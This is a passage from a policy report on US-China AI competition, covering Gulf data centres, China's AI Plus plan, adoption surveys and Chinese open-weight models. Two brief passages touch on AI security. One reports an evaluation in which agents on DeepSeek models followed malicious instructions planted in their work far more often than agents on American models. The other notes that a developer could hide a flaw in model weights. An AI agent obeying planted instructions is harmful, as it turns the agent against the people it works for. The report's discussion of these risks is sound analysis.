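The Carnegie ranking leaves out the war, but the researchers also calculated results for a short war and a long one. In the short war, construction takes six months longer, building costs other than computing equipment rise 10%, and insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. The UAE's centre is then worth 1.7% less than the American one. In the long war, the delay is a year, building costs rise 20%, and insurance costs 1%. The UAE then falls to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

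Even the long-war case may understate the costs. After the fighting began, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose 19-fold to 5% of the amount covered ($5 million for $100 million of cover), five times the highest rate in the model. Prices may have fallen since, and owners may insure only part of a site, but neither case includes the cost of an actual hit.

The region's electricity is also limited. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. A 5-gigawatt campus running all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, or more than 5% of the Gulf total.

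CNAS still supports the Gulf projects, provided that security is strict and the most advanced training stays in the United States and its closest allies. The Carnegie researchers are warier, citing Gulf governments' close ties with China and interest in surveillance. They would still build in the Gulf, but warn against relying on it so heavily that dependence on chips from one dangerous region is replaced by dependence on data centres in another.

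### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Allies have reason to worry about the United States as well. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. One of them, Fable 5, had been public for only a few days when someone found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Rhodium Group notes that the withdrawal affected all users, and describes a backlash from companies and *middle powers* (countries with some influence but no frontier models of their own).

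The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks and affected American customers too, so it wasn't aimed at allies. But it showed how quickly one government could cut off every customer of a leading model. A country that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access even if it had Nvidia chips on its own territory. A government can tax, inspect and regulate a data centre on its soil, but an American company may still own the chips and control the model. Even a model that keeps running locally falls behind without updates from its developer.

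Many governments therefore want more than a promise of access. France and the UAE are planning a joint AI data centre worth more than $30 billion, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for middle powers to form their own coalitions. Open-weight models also appeal to these governments because nobody can withdraw a copy that a country already has. Rhodium Group doubts that most middle powers can achieve real independence, because no country outside China could realistically supply nearly every layer of AI technology for itself. Middle powers can still reduce their dependence on any one supplier, and each step they take weakens US control over the pooled compute.

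### Who counts as trusted

The United States has also begun pressing its partners to choose between American and Chinese AI initiatives. In August 2026 a leaked State Department letter warned 35 of them that they couldn't belong to both, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*. *Pax Silica* (2026), by the same reporter, describes the letter as a draft and says its intended recipients had signed either the Pax Silica partnership or a related statement on AI. Many countries trade heavily with both powers, so forcing them to choose could drive some away from the American group.

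Americans who favour a coalition disagree about its members. The Carnegie researchers want a coalition of democracies, including India. Rhodium Group's version includes the G7, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel, but not India or the Gulf states. CNAS names six priority partners: the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India, Australia and the United Kingdom.

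The disagreement affects policy towards Brazil. CNAS wants to use AI deals to bring the country closer to the United States, but the Commerce Department's November rule requires chip licences for Brazil and other countries.

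## Spreading AI through the domestic economy

China's emphasis on applications has some historical support, because countries have often gained more from using a new technology widely than from inventing it. But it's unclear whether China is spreading AI through its economy faster than the United States. China has more users and far more factory robots, while Americans probably use AI at least as much per person. Neither country shows much sign yet of large productivity gains.

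### Ding's theory of diffusion

The best-known version of the historical argument is in the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding writes about *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving and have uses in nearly every industry. He argues that the country that gains most from such a technology is the one where it spreads furthest, even if many of the key inventions came from elsewhere. A common view is that a country rises by dominating the newest industries while their profits are highest, but Ding argues that most of the growth comes later, sometimes decades later, as ordinary industries learn to use the technology.

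Ding thinks some countries spread a technology faster because they train far more people to work with it. A factory that buys a new kind of machine needs engineers who can fit it into the production line and repair it. There must be many of these engineers, though they don't have to be brilliant, and they need similar training so that a method that works in one firm will work in the next. Ding calls the schools, professional societies and standards bodies that make this possible a country's "skill infrastructure".

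Ding's account of the late nineteenth century shows how this works. German companies led the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding gives much of the credit to machine tools, which cut metal parts accurately enough to be interchangeable. American gunmakers developed the methods, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars adopted them. Colleges and technical institutes trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, whose professional society helped to standardise parts and practices. In Ding's view, neither Britain nor Germany trained engineers for this practical work on the same scale.

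The United States also had a huge home market, plenty of raw materials, and high wages that made machines worth buying, so it's hard to say how much the engineers contributed. Ding's book has only three historical cases, and none of them isolates the effect of a single factor.

Still, spreading AI widely could matter more than having the best model. For example, if the best model raises productivity by 10% wherever people use it and reaches 30% of a country's work, output rises by 3%. If a cheaper model raises productivity by only 9% but reaches 40% of the work in another country, output there rises by 3.6%.

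### Why AI may reward the leader more

That arithmetic assumes that a slightly worse model is only slightly less useful. This is often true when a person checks each answer, but it can be badly wrong when an AI system does a long job alone. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the job correctly 82% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will succeed only 54% of the time. An employer might give the work to the first model but not the second.

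AI may also supply some of the skill that Ding considers scarce. A coding agent can read a company's software and write the changes it needs, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the number of code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and store code, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. This happened without first training a new generation of engineers. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells coding agents, so it has an interest in this growth, but a 28-fold rise in ten months is much faster than anything in Ding's historical cases.

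Changing how people work is usually harder than changing code. A hospital that wants AI to read its scans has to connect old record systems, decide who is liable for mistakes, and change its doctors' daily routines. A better model helps with some of this, but the hospital still has to give it access to the records. Ding expects AI to take decades to have its full economic effect, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

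The strongest objection to applying his theory to AI is that AI may improve itself. None of the earlier technologies did much of the research on its own successor. If self-improvement put the leader far ahead, wide use of an older model elsewhere would do little to offset that lead.

### What AI Plus asks for

China's main programme for spreading AI is "AI Plus". The State Council, the country's top executive body, set it out in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, released on 26 August 2025. The council wants AI integrated into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, public governance, and international cooperation.

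Under the plan, the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices and AI agents is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan gives no percentage for 2035, when China should have fully entered a "smart society".

Other accounts of these targets differ. Rhodium Group dates the 90% target to 2029. *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025) describes the 70% target as adoption of AI applications in the six fields. The newsletter Geopolitechs describes it as AI products becoming daily necessities for more than 70% of people in China. The official text supports the dates 2027 and 2030 but doesn't specify what the percentages measure, which could be the share of people, households, companies or devices sold. The Chinese original, 国务院 (2025), is even vaguer because its target covers applications "such as" smart devices and agents.

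Rhodium Group fairly calls the targets vague and hard to quantify. The State Council's examples of smart devices include connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, household robots and wearables. If a new phone with an AI assistant counts, China could get most of the way to 70% as people replace their old phones, without any company changing how it works. If only active use of generative AI counts, the target is extremely ambitious. Microsoft's latest estimate for China, from late 2025, is 16.3% of the working-age population, so use would have to rise more than fourfold in about two years.

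The policy measures are more concrete than the targets. The State Council wants national "pilot bases" where industries can test AI applications before using them in production, and rules that tolerate failed trials. It plans to use government procurement to create demand, and to encourage universities to give students course credit for open-source work. It also calls for AI education at every level, training for existing workers, and common technical standards, which are close to what Ding means by skill infrastructure.

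Local governments supply some of the money. Shanghai, for example, has offered companies vouchers to spend on compute or on using AI models. A voucher lowers the cost of a first trial, which helps a small company that isn't sure AI will be worth the money. It helps less if the company's main problem is that nobody on staff knows how to use AI.

Beijing has since added plans for particular sectors. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers factories. The plan includes choosing 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", presumably for other manufacturers to copy.

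AI Plus covers compute as well as applications. The document calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, and for a better national network to share computing capacity.

### How wider use could build an advantage

Applications can make up for a shortage of compute only if using AI now makes a country stronger later. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which developers improve Chinese models because they are widely used, and the improvements attract more users. Luong also expects cheap open models to strengthen China's lead in manufacturing. The evidence is much better for some parts of this argument than for others.

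Wide use can lower costs, because a developer spreads the expense of building a model over more customers and has more reason to make it cheap to run. Chinese models are cheap, but when Chinese developers publish them, companies in other countries can also use them to cut costs. Rhodium Group reports that American companies are moving routine tasks to cheap open-weight models and saving frontier models for their hardest work.

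Low prices also make it harder to earn money for research. CSIS reports that the total profits of China's electric-car makers fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024, even though the industry was one of the country's great successes. Local governments provide about 80% of the state support for Chinese industries, and each promotes its own firms, so too many companies end up selling similar products. If AI follows the same pattern, Chinese users will benefit, but Chinese laboratories won't have much to spend on the next model.

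The argument about data is plausible but mostly untested. CSIS suggests only that heavy use "could" give China an edge in narrow fields. A chatbot used by a billion people produces a lot of conversation, but much of it may be repetitive, and American chatbots have many users too. Records of how a factory robot drops a part or a car avoids a cyclist are harder to find elsewhere, but companies may not want to share them, and data from one factory may not help much in another. Nobody has shown that this kind of data has made Chinese AI better overall.

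Manufacturing is the most convincing link. Rhodium Group describes how China's dense network of electronics suppliers lets companies redesign a robot quickly and build it in large numbers. China also controls much of the supply of the magnets and batteries that robots need, so it could delay American production. This evidence shows that manufacturing helps China build machines that use AI, but there is less evidence that AI in turn makes Chinese manufacturing more productive.

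A RAND study from August 2026 used a dataset of 1,181 American and Chinese firms that develop AI. Zhou (2026) reproduces much of the study in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, although RAND did not survey the firms about their use of AI, as that title might suggest. Only about a fifth of the developers in each country make foundation models, the large general models that other products build on. American developers are more concentrated in software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, while more of the Chinese developers work on robotics, self-driving, manufacturing, transport and energy.

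So the two countries' developers seem to specialise as is usually claimed. But a count of firms that sell factory AI doesn't show how many factories have bought it. RAND's researchers warn against judging either country by its official plans or a handful of famous companies.

### How many people use AI

The figures Microsoft published in November 2025, 26.3% for the United States and 15.4% for China, cover the first half of that year. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) gives 28.3% and 16.3% for the second half, so the gap widened from 10.9 to 12.0 percentage points.

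If CSIS's user totals imply the right working-age populations, about 62 million Americans and 159 million Chinese people used AI. China's lead in total users hardly changed, and an average American was still about 1.7 times as likely to use AI as an average Chinese person.

The American share has kept rising, to 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026 and 33.0% in the second, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a report on Microsoft's September update. Microsoft also listed the 15 economies where the share of users had grown fastest since the first half of 2025. The slowest of them was Russia, where the share had grown by 24.6%, and China wasn't on the list. If Microsoft still measured China in the same way, China's share in the first quarter was no higher than about 19%.

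These figures depend on how well Microsoft can measure AI use in China. Microsoft starts with anonymous data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for each country's devices, operating systems and internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in parts of China, which makes the estimate less certain. Many Chinese people also use AI on their phones, in apps unconnected to Microsoft.

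The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than three times Microsoft's figure for around the same time. A government that wants to show rapid adoption may count generously, but the difference is too large to ignore.

Microsoft may be undercounting Americans too. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2025, and about 55% said they used generative AI. If nearly all of China's 515 million users were of working age, they would make up about 53% of China's working-age population, but some must be children or pensioners, so the true share is lower. Even so, the survey and the Chinese user count suggest a much smaller American lead per head than Microsoft's figures do, and a larger Chinese lead in total users.

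None of these figures shows how heavily people use AI.

### How many firms use AI

Surveys of firms are even harder to compare. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who were asked the same questions in each country between November 2025 and January 2026. In that survey, 69% of firms said they used AI. But the US Census Bureau found that only 17% to 20% of American businesses used it between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

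Company size probably explains much of the difference. The Census Bureau's survey represents all American businesses, most of which are very small, and it found more AI use among larger ones. The wording of the question also matters, because an executive may count a few employees with chatbots as "using AI". Two serious surveys of American firms differ by a factor of more than three, so comparing countries using figures from different surveys is nearly useless.

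Surveys that asked the same questions in both countries are more helpful, though they're older. In 2024 the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes found that 83% of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65% of American ones. But NBC Connecticut's *China is leading on GenAI experimentation, but lags U.S. in implementation* reports that only 19% of the Chinese organisations had fully implemented the technology, compared with 24% in the United States. People often cite the 83% figure as proof that China leads in adoption, but it includes the 64% of Chinese organisations that were only running initial experiments.

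A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found that 56% of respondents in Greater China and 57% in North America used AI. CSIS adds that 25% of respondents in Greater China used it regularly for work, compared with 15% in North America. The shares using it both for work and in private life were 31% in Greater China and 42% in North America. These groups add up to the 56% and 57% totals, so the first group seems to be people who used AI only for work. If so, about the same share of respondents in each region used AI at work, and more of the North Americans also used it at home.

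| What the survey measured | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who used generative AI, late 2025 | 28.3% | 16.3% | Microsoft |
| Organisations using generative AI, including trials, 2024 | 65% | 83% | SAS, cited by CSIS |
| Organisations that had fully implemented it, 2024 | 24% | 19% | SAS |
| Respondents using AI, 2025 | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) | McKinsey, cited by CSIS |

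China's clearest lead in the table is in trying AI. Those trials may lead to regular use, since every company has to start with a trial, and two years is a long time in AI. But no good recent survey of both countries shows how many have.

### Robots in factories

China clearly leads in factory robots. CSIS puts the number in operation in 2024 at 2,027,200 in China and 393,700 in the United States, a ratio of more than five to one. The ratio for new robots is larger. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 295,000 installed in China that year, more than half the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States.

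China also has many more factory workers. If it has about 100 million and the United States about 13 million, there are roughly 200 robots per 10,000 factory workers in China and 300 in the United States. Estimates of the Chinese workforce vary a lot, and a lower one could put China ahead on this measure. Robots per worker is a better guide to how automated a typical factory is, while the total number of robots is a better guide to how much experience robot makers are getting.

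Factory robots also don't necessarily use much AI. Many follow a fixed program, welding the same seam or lifting the same part all day. China's two million robots give its companies engineers, suppliers and customers for smarter machines, but they shouldn't count as two million cases of AI adoption.

China is trying to make that connection. The government made "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a physical machine, a national priority in March 2025, and in 2026 it issued a set of standards for humanoid robots. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that the industry was approaching its own "ChatGPT moment", which would follow critical breakthroughs in software. Even Wang, who has a commercial reason to be optimistic, puts those breakthroughs in the future. They may also depend on better models, where the country with more compute has an advantage.

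### What firms have gained

Ding's theory is about economic growth, so the best test of the strategy is whether AI makes firms more productive. So far there is little evidence that it does. The executives in the four-country survey reported only small effects on employment and productivity, although most of their firms used AI. The survey didn't cover China, and it ended in January 2026, before more capable agents came out later that year.

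In a September survey of 205 executives in China, almost half also said that returns on AI had fallen short of expectations, and many couldn't clearly calculate what they had gained, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026). A company can benefit from AI and still be disappointed if it expected too much.

The gains also seem very uneven. In PwC's *Global AI Performance Study China Report* (2026), which is based on 1,217 companies worldwide, the leading 20% captured 74% of the economic gains from AI. On average, a leading company gained about 11 times as much as one of the rest. PwC sells advice on how to join the leaders, but its finding that many heavy users have no measurable return is unlikely to help promote AI.

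This pattern fits Ding's argument quite well. If a few firms gain a great deal from tools that everyone can buy, the difference probably lies more in the firms' skills and organisation than in the tools. So a country could raise the share of firms using AI to 70% or 90% and see little growth if most of them used it badly.

### Compute and China's capacity for diffusion

Microsoft's figures show more AI use per head in the United States, which has more compute, than in China. This counts against the view that China has chosen diffusion while the United States has chosen the frontier. But other countries' results suggest that compute isn't the main reason for the gap. In late 2025 the United States ranked 24th in AI use, behind France, Spain and Poland, which all have far less compute. The leaders were the United Arab Emirates at 64.0% and Singapore at 60.9%.

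Income and digital infrastructure seem to matter more. Microsoft put AI use at 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South. China's 16.3% matched the world average and was close to Brazil's 17.1% and Mexico's 17.8%. On this measure, China is adopting AI about as fast as expected for a middle-income country, and its strategy has not obviously raised adoption. The figure is too early to judge AI Plus, which was only a few months old at the time.

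South Korea's AI adoption rate rose quickly, from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. The American rate started at almost the same level and rose to 33.0%. Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for AI-generated pictures and, above all, OpenAI's models becoming much better at Korean. GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Better American models helped AI to spread, and it spread faster in South Korea than in the United States.

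Compute could become a tighter limit on adoption as more people run agents all day.

In a 2023 paper, Ding argued that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Using indicators from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, he found that China ranked on average about 14th in the world for its capacity to innovate but about 47th for its capacity to spread innovations. He also found that far fewer Chinese than American universities had the staff to train AI engineers to a good basic standard. If he's right, the theory that people use to defend China's strategy favours the United States.

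These figures are several years old, and some technologies have spread extremely fast in China. Geopolitechs compares the hopes for AI Plus with the rise of mobile payments, which reached almost the whole country between 2015 and 2018. That comparison works best for consumer apps. A shopkeeper could start taking mobile payments by printing a code and sticking it to the counter, but a factory that wants AI to plan its production needs clean data, compatible software and people who understand both the machines and the model. The State Council's plans for education and training may eventually supply those people, but the Council's first target is for 2027, and most students who began an engineering degree when that target was announced won't graduate until 2029.

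## Open-weight models and markets abroad

Chinese companies can win users abroad without enough chips to serve them, because they publish their models' weights and other companies run the models on their own hardware. This has made Chinese models very popular with developers around the world, including Americans. But the Chinese companies have earned much less money from this than their models' share of use suggests, and customers can switch to another model fairly easily.

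### What a developer short of compute gains

By late July 2026, less than two weeks after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot had stopped taking new users because it was short of compute, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Because K3 is an open-weight model, it could keep spreading through other companies' data centres, whereas a company that sells access only through its own servers would have lost the customers it turned away. The host pays for the chips and electricity, and Moonshot can save its compute for developing the next model.

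Smaller models don't need a data centre to run. QOSHE's *China's AI Heist* (2026) describes open-weight models moving onto laptops and phones, where they run on the user's own chip.

Publishing the weights also lets outside developers adapt the models to particular jobs. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* compares 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 adaptations by other developers. In every size class, the best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, and small models gained the most. The comparison favors the adaptations because there were more than nine times as many of them, and the best of a large group will score well partly by luck. Still, good adaptations make a model useful to more people and require no compute from the original developer.

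Governments also like open weights because no vendor can withdraw them, as Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). But they still need chips to run the models, and outside China those chips are nearly always American designs.

### Price competition

Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so they compete to run it cheaply. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost about a twelfth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Analysts at OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, say Chinese open models are 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading American ones. Baker estimates that MiniMax's M4 costs roughly a quarter as much as American frontier models.

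V4-Pro's test results are comparable to GPT-5.5's, as Fortune reports, but only on easier tests. Whether the cheaper model saves money therefore depends on what a failure costs. If a task costs $1.20 with GPT-5.5 and $0.10 with V4, V4 saves $110 on 100 tasks. On CAISI's difficult PortBench test, GPT-5.5 succeeded 78% of the time and V4 44%. At those rates, V4 would fail 34 more of the 100 tasks, so it would save money overall only if each failure cost less than about $3.20, which is less than a few minutes of a programmer's time costs. On easy tasks, where the success rates might be 99.7% and 96%, V4 would fail only about four more times in 100 and would save money unless each failure cost more than about $30.

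This helps explain why companies divide their work between cheap open models and frontier models. OpenRouter's data show a similar split.

### What OpenRouter's figures show

Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, against 33% for American developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain. The Chinese share had grown extremely fast. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* gives earlier shares from a study that OpenRouter helped to write, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* covers a week in November 2026.

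| Period | Chinese share of use on OpenRouter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.2% | ARY News |
| Best months of 2025 | nearly 30% | ARY News |
| July 2026 | about 66% | Akimitsu |
| 16–22 November 2026 | at least 53% | Yicai Global |

The November figure covers only the nine most-used models, so it doesn't show a decline. Six of the nine were Chinese and processed 111 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens, while the three American models processed 19 trillion. The other 38% of tokens went to models outside the top nine, some of which were probably Chinese too.

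Akimitsu warns that the July figure is only a snapshot of one platform. OpenRouter's data leave out the model makers' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own machines. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) put the platform's share of the world's tokens at only 1–2% in February, and noted that it is used disproportionately for open models. This makes sense because a company that wants only Claude can buy it from Anthropic, while a company looking for the cheapest host of an open model has a good reason to use OpenRouter. Free offers also distort the counts, and Dataconomy reports that they raised the token count of MiniMax's M2.5.

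Tokens are also a poor measure of useful work. An agent sends its instructions and files back to the model at every step, so it can use many tokens on one job. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that the average request from an agent in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but 21% of requests.

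Open-weight models from all countries handled 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. By those figures, users spent about ten times as much per token on closed models as on open-weight ones.

凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) adds that seven Chinese developers had 83% of the open-weight tokens over the year. If they also received 83% of the spending on open-weight models, they took a little over a fifth of all spending on OpenRouter. DeepSeek had 46% of open-weight tokens but only 31% of the spending on them.

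The sums are also small. The average price on OpenRouter fell from $0.88 per million tokens in early January to $0.14 in late November. At that price, the 250 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handled in the last full week of November would cost about $35 million, or $1.8 billion over a year, even if customers paid for every token.

American models are strongest where customers spend the most. Writing software from a plan or specification is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to 陈's (2026) report for a Chinese state-run site, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*.

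Download counts favour Chinese models too, but they are even harder to interpret. An automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads, according to Fortune, and have replaced Meta's Llama as the most downloaded open family. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead*, a secondary source, says that developers have built more than 200,000 models on Qwen. It gives Chinese models 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%, with the other two-thirds going to neither.

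### Whether the controls pushed China towards openness

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* tests whether American restrictions increased Chinese interest in open models. The researchers counted GitHub *forks*, copies of a software project that developers make to use or change it, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared projects related to large language models with other software, and compared China-associated developers with US-associated ones.

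After these events, the average language-model project gained 0.143 extra forks a week from the Chinese group and 0.012 from the American group. The difference was largest around the controls on advanced chips.

The weakest part of the study is its method for locating developers, which assigns forks from the first 18 hours of each day to China and those from the last six to the United States. If the times are in universal time, as GitHub's usually are, the Chinese group includes the whole working day in Europe and India, and the morning on the American east coast. If forks were spread evenly through the day, the Chinese group would show three times the American rise even if interest grew equally everywhere. The study found a ratio of twelve to one, so the method probably explains some but not all of the difference.

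The results are consistent with the idea that controls made open models more attractive in China, but they don't establish it, because other events happened in the same weeks. China's National Day holiday ended on the day of the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls. Comparing language-model projects with other software helps to correct for the holiday, but not for excitement about V3. Beijing was also promoting open and collaborative innovation as early as 2015, long before the chip controls.

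The researchers report that Chinese work on efficient AI, such as compressing models or running them on phones, grew faster than American work after October 2022. But they compared numbers of papers and authors, not the share of each country's AI research devoted to efficiency. China's numbers would have risen as its AI research expanded, even if its scientists' interests had stayed the same.

The findings about use outside China are more solid. American and Chinese research papers mention Chinese open models at similar rates, and papers from companies in both countries show only a modest preference for domestic models. US patents, however, often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. The researchers suspect that companies' lawyers are wary of naming Chinese models. Publication delay may be a simpler explanation. The US patent office normally publishes applications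 18 months after filing, so most of those public by mid-2026 date from before DeepSeek became famous in January 2025.

### Chinese models on American chips

Few of the Chinese models in use abroad run on Chinese chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Sam Bresnick, Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, 2026) argues that this creates a contradiction in American policy. China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for foreign customers. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than half of the cloud market. Many of these data centres rent capacity to companies that serve Chinese models. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

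Bresnick argues that the Trump administration's success in exporting chips is undermining its effort to export models, because every new data centre gives Chinese models another place to run.

Some supporters of chip exports see the same problem. Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order on exporting American AI, warned that the United States could subsidise data centres abroad that end up running Chinese models, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*. He suggested that American model developers help build the data centres and run AI services in them. Customers would then be offered American models first, but a foreign owner of the chips could still install Qwen later.

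The November 2026 rule on remote access doesn't close this route, because it limits the compute that data centres supply to Chinese companies. American or Malaysian companies can still run the published weights. The rule may even give Chinese developers more reason to publish their weights, since other companies could then serve foreign customers if the developers can't rent chips abroad to do so themselves.

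American companies earn most of the money from this arrangement. When a customer uses a DeepSeek model through Amazon, Amazon collects the payment, and an American company has usually designed the chip the model runs on. Moonshot wants a larger share, and the licence for its K3 model requires companies that serve the model and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms. In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, asking for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to unnamed sources in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). At 30%, the American hosts would still keep 70%, out of which they would have to pay for chips and electricity.

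Bresnick is right that exporting chips doesn't necessarily mean exporting models. It's less clear that the United States would gain by stopping its companies from hosting Chinese models. Some customers would switch to American ones, but others would find a foreign host or run the weights themselves. The argument for stopping them is strongest for data centres that American taxpayers help fund, since those exist partly to spread American AI. It is also stronger when American laboratories are short of chips.

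The American lead over China in compute, about 8 to 1, is calculated by who uses the chips, so a chip on which Amazon runs DeepSeek counts as American. Chinese models can therefore run on far more compute than Chinese companies have.

### How much influence this brings

Low prices could make Chinese AI the default choice in much of the world. Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected this particularly in developing countries, where "good enough" models in local languages may meet most customers' needs. It noted that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets within weeks of its release. The app gives DeepSeek a direct relationship with its users, but it runs on DeepSeek's own servers, so it uses compute that DeepSeek would save if others hosted its published weights.

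Companies that run the weights themselves are much less dependent on China. They can keep using their copy indefinitely, alter it, or replace it with another model. Llama shows how easily an open model can lose its users. It led the field in 2023 and 2024, but by August 2026 it had less than 1% of the traffic that Fortune cites. A company that has adapted Qwen to its own data and trained its staff to use it will be slower to switch, but Llama's users had done that kind of work too.

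Beijing can hold back new models, though it can't recall those already published. According to Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, Chinese officials have reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to some of the most advanced models. Such restrictions would put pressure on customers who need the latest Chinese model, but would also give them a good reason to stop using Chinese models. They would also conflict with Xi Jinping's public call in July 2026 for more open-source development.

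The benefits for China's reputation and its influence over standards are harder to measure. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, sees open models as part of Beijing's plan to displace the United States as the leading power. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe Chinese diplomats promoting their country's role in UN rules on AI. Neither source shows that using Chinese models changes how a country votes or which rules it adopts. On technical standards, the effect may even favour the United States, because a Chinese model that runs on Nvidia chips gives developers more reason to learn Nvidia's software rather than Huawei's.

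China could also gain by reducing American profits, even if it earns little itself. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) argues that cheap Chinese models, which it says depend partly on theft, threaten the returns on about $700 billion of American investment in a single year. Chinese companies can tolerate lower prices more easily because they have invested less. Baker cites an estimate of about $140 billion for Chinese spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. He calls this an order of magnitude less than American spending, but it is a fifth of the $700 billion figure.

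There is little sign of this damage so far. Paid spending on OpenRouter grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November 2026, and most of it went to closed models. But spending has not kept up with token use since early October, and OpenRouter suggests that customers may be watching their costs more closely. If customers start using cheap models for harder work, the risk to American developers will grow.

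### Security concerns

The security risk depends largely on who runs the model. DeepSeek's own service sends users' data to servers in China, where Chinese intelligence agencies may be able to get it. A company that runs the weights on its own servers, or uses an American host, avoids that problem, as the newsletter Memorandum explains. Early in 2025 Italy blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices. Meanwhile, Airbnb and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase use Chinese open-weight models.

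Running a model locally doesn't remove every risk. In September 2025 CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI has a stake in the result, but an easily hijacked agent is a danger to a company that gives it access to email or payments. A developer could also hide a flaw in the weights, and buyers have no reliable way to rule that out.

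Users can fix some faults in Chinese open-weight models themselves. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. A bank or a defence ministry may still decide that checking and fixing a Chinese model costs more than it saves. Such institutions are among the customers most willing to pay for an American model.

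### American open models

Hsu thinks banning Chinese models would be a mistake, and a ban would be hard to enforce against copies people already have. The main American alternative is to offer better open models. The Department of Energy has started a Genesis Open Models Initiative for scientific research, and Nvidia and other technology companies have said jointly that American leadership depends partly on widely used open models. Nvidia has also taken over Hugging Face, where Chinese developers publish much of their work.

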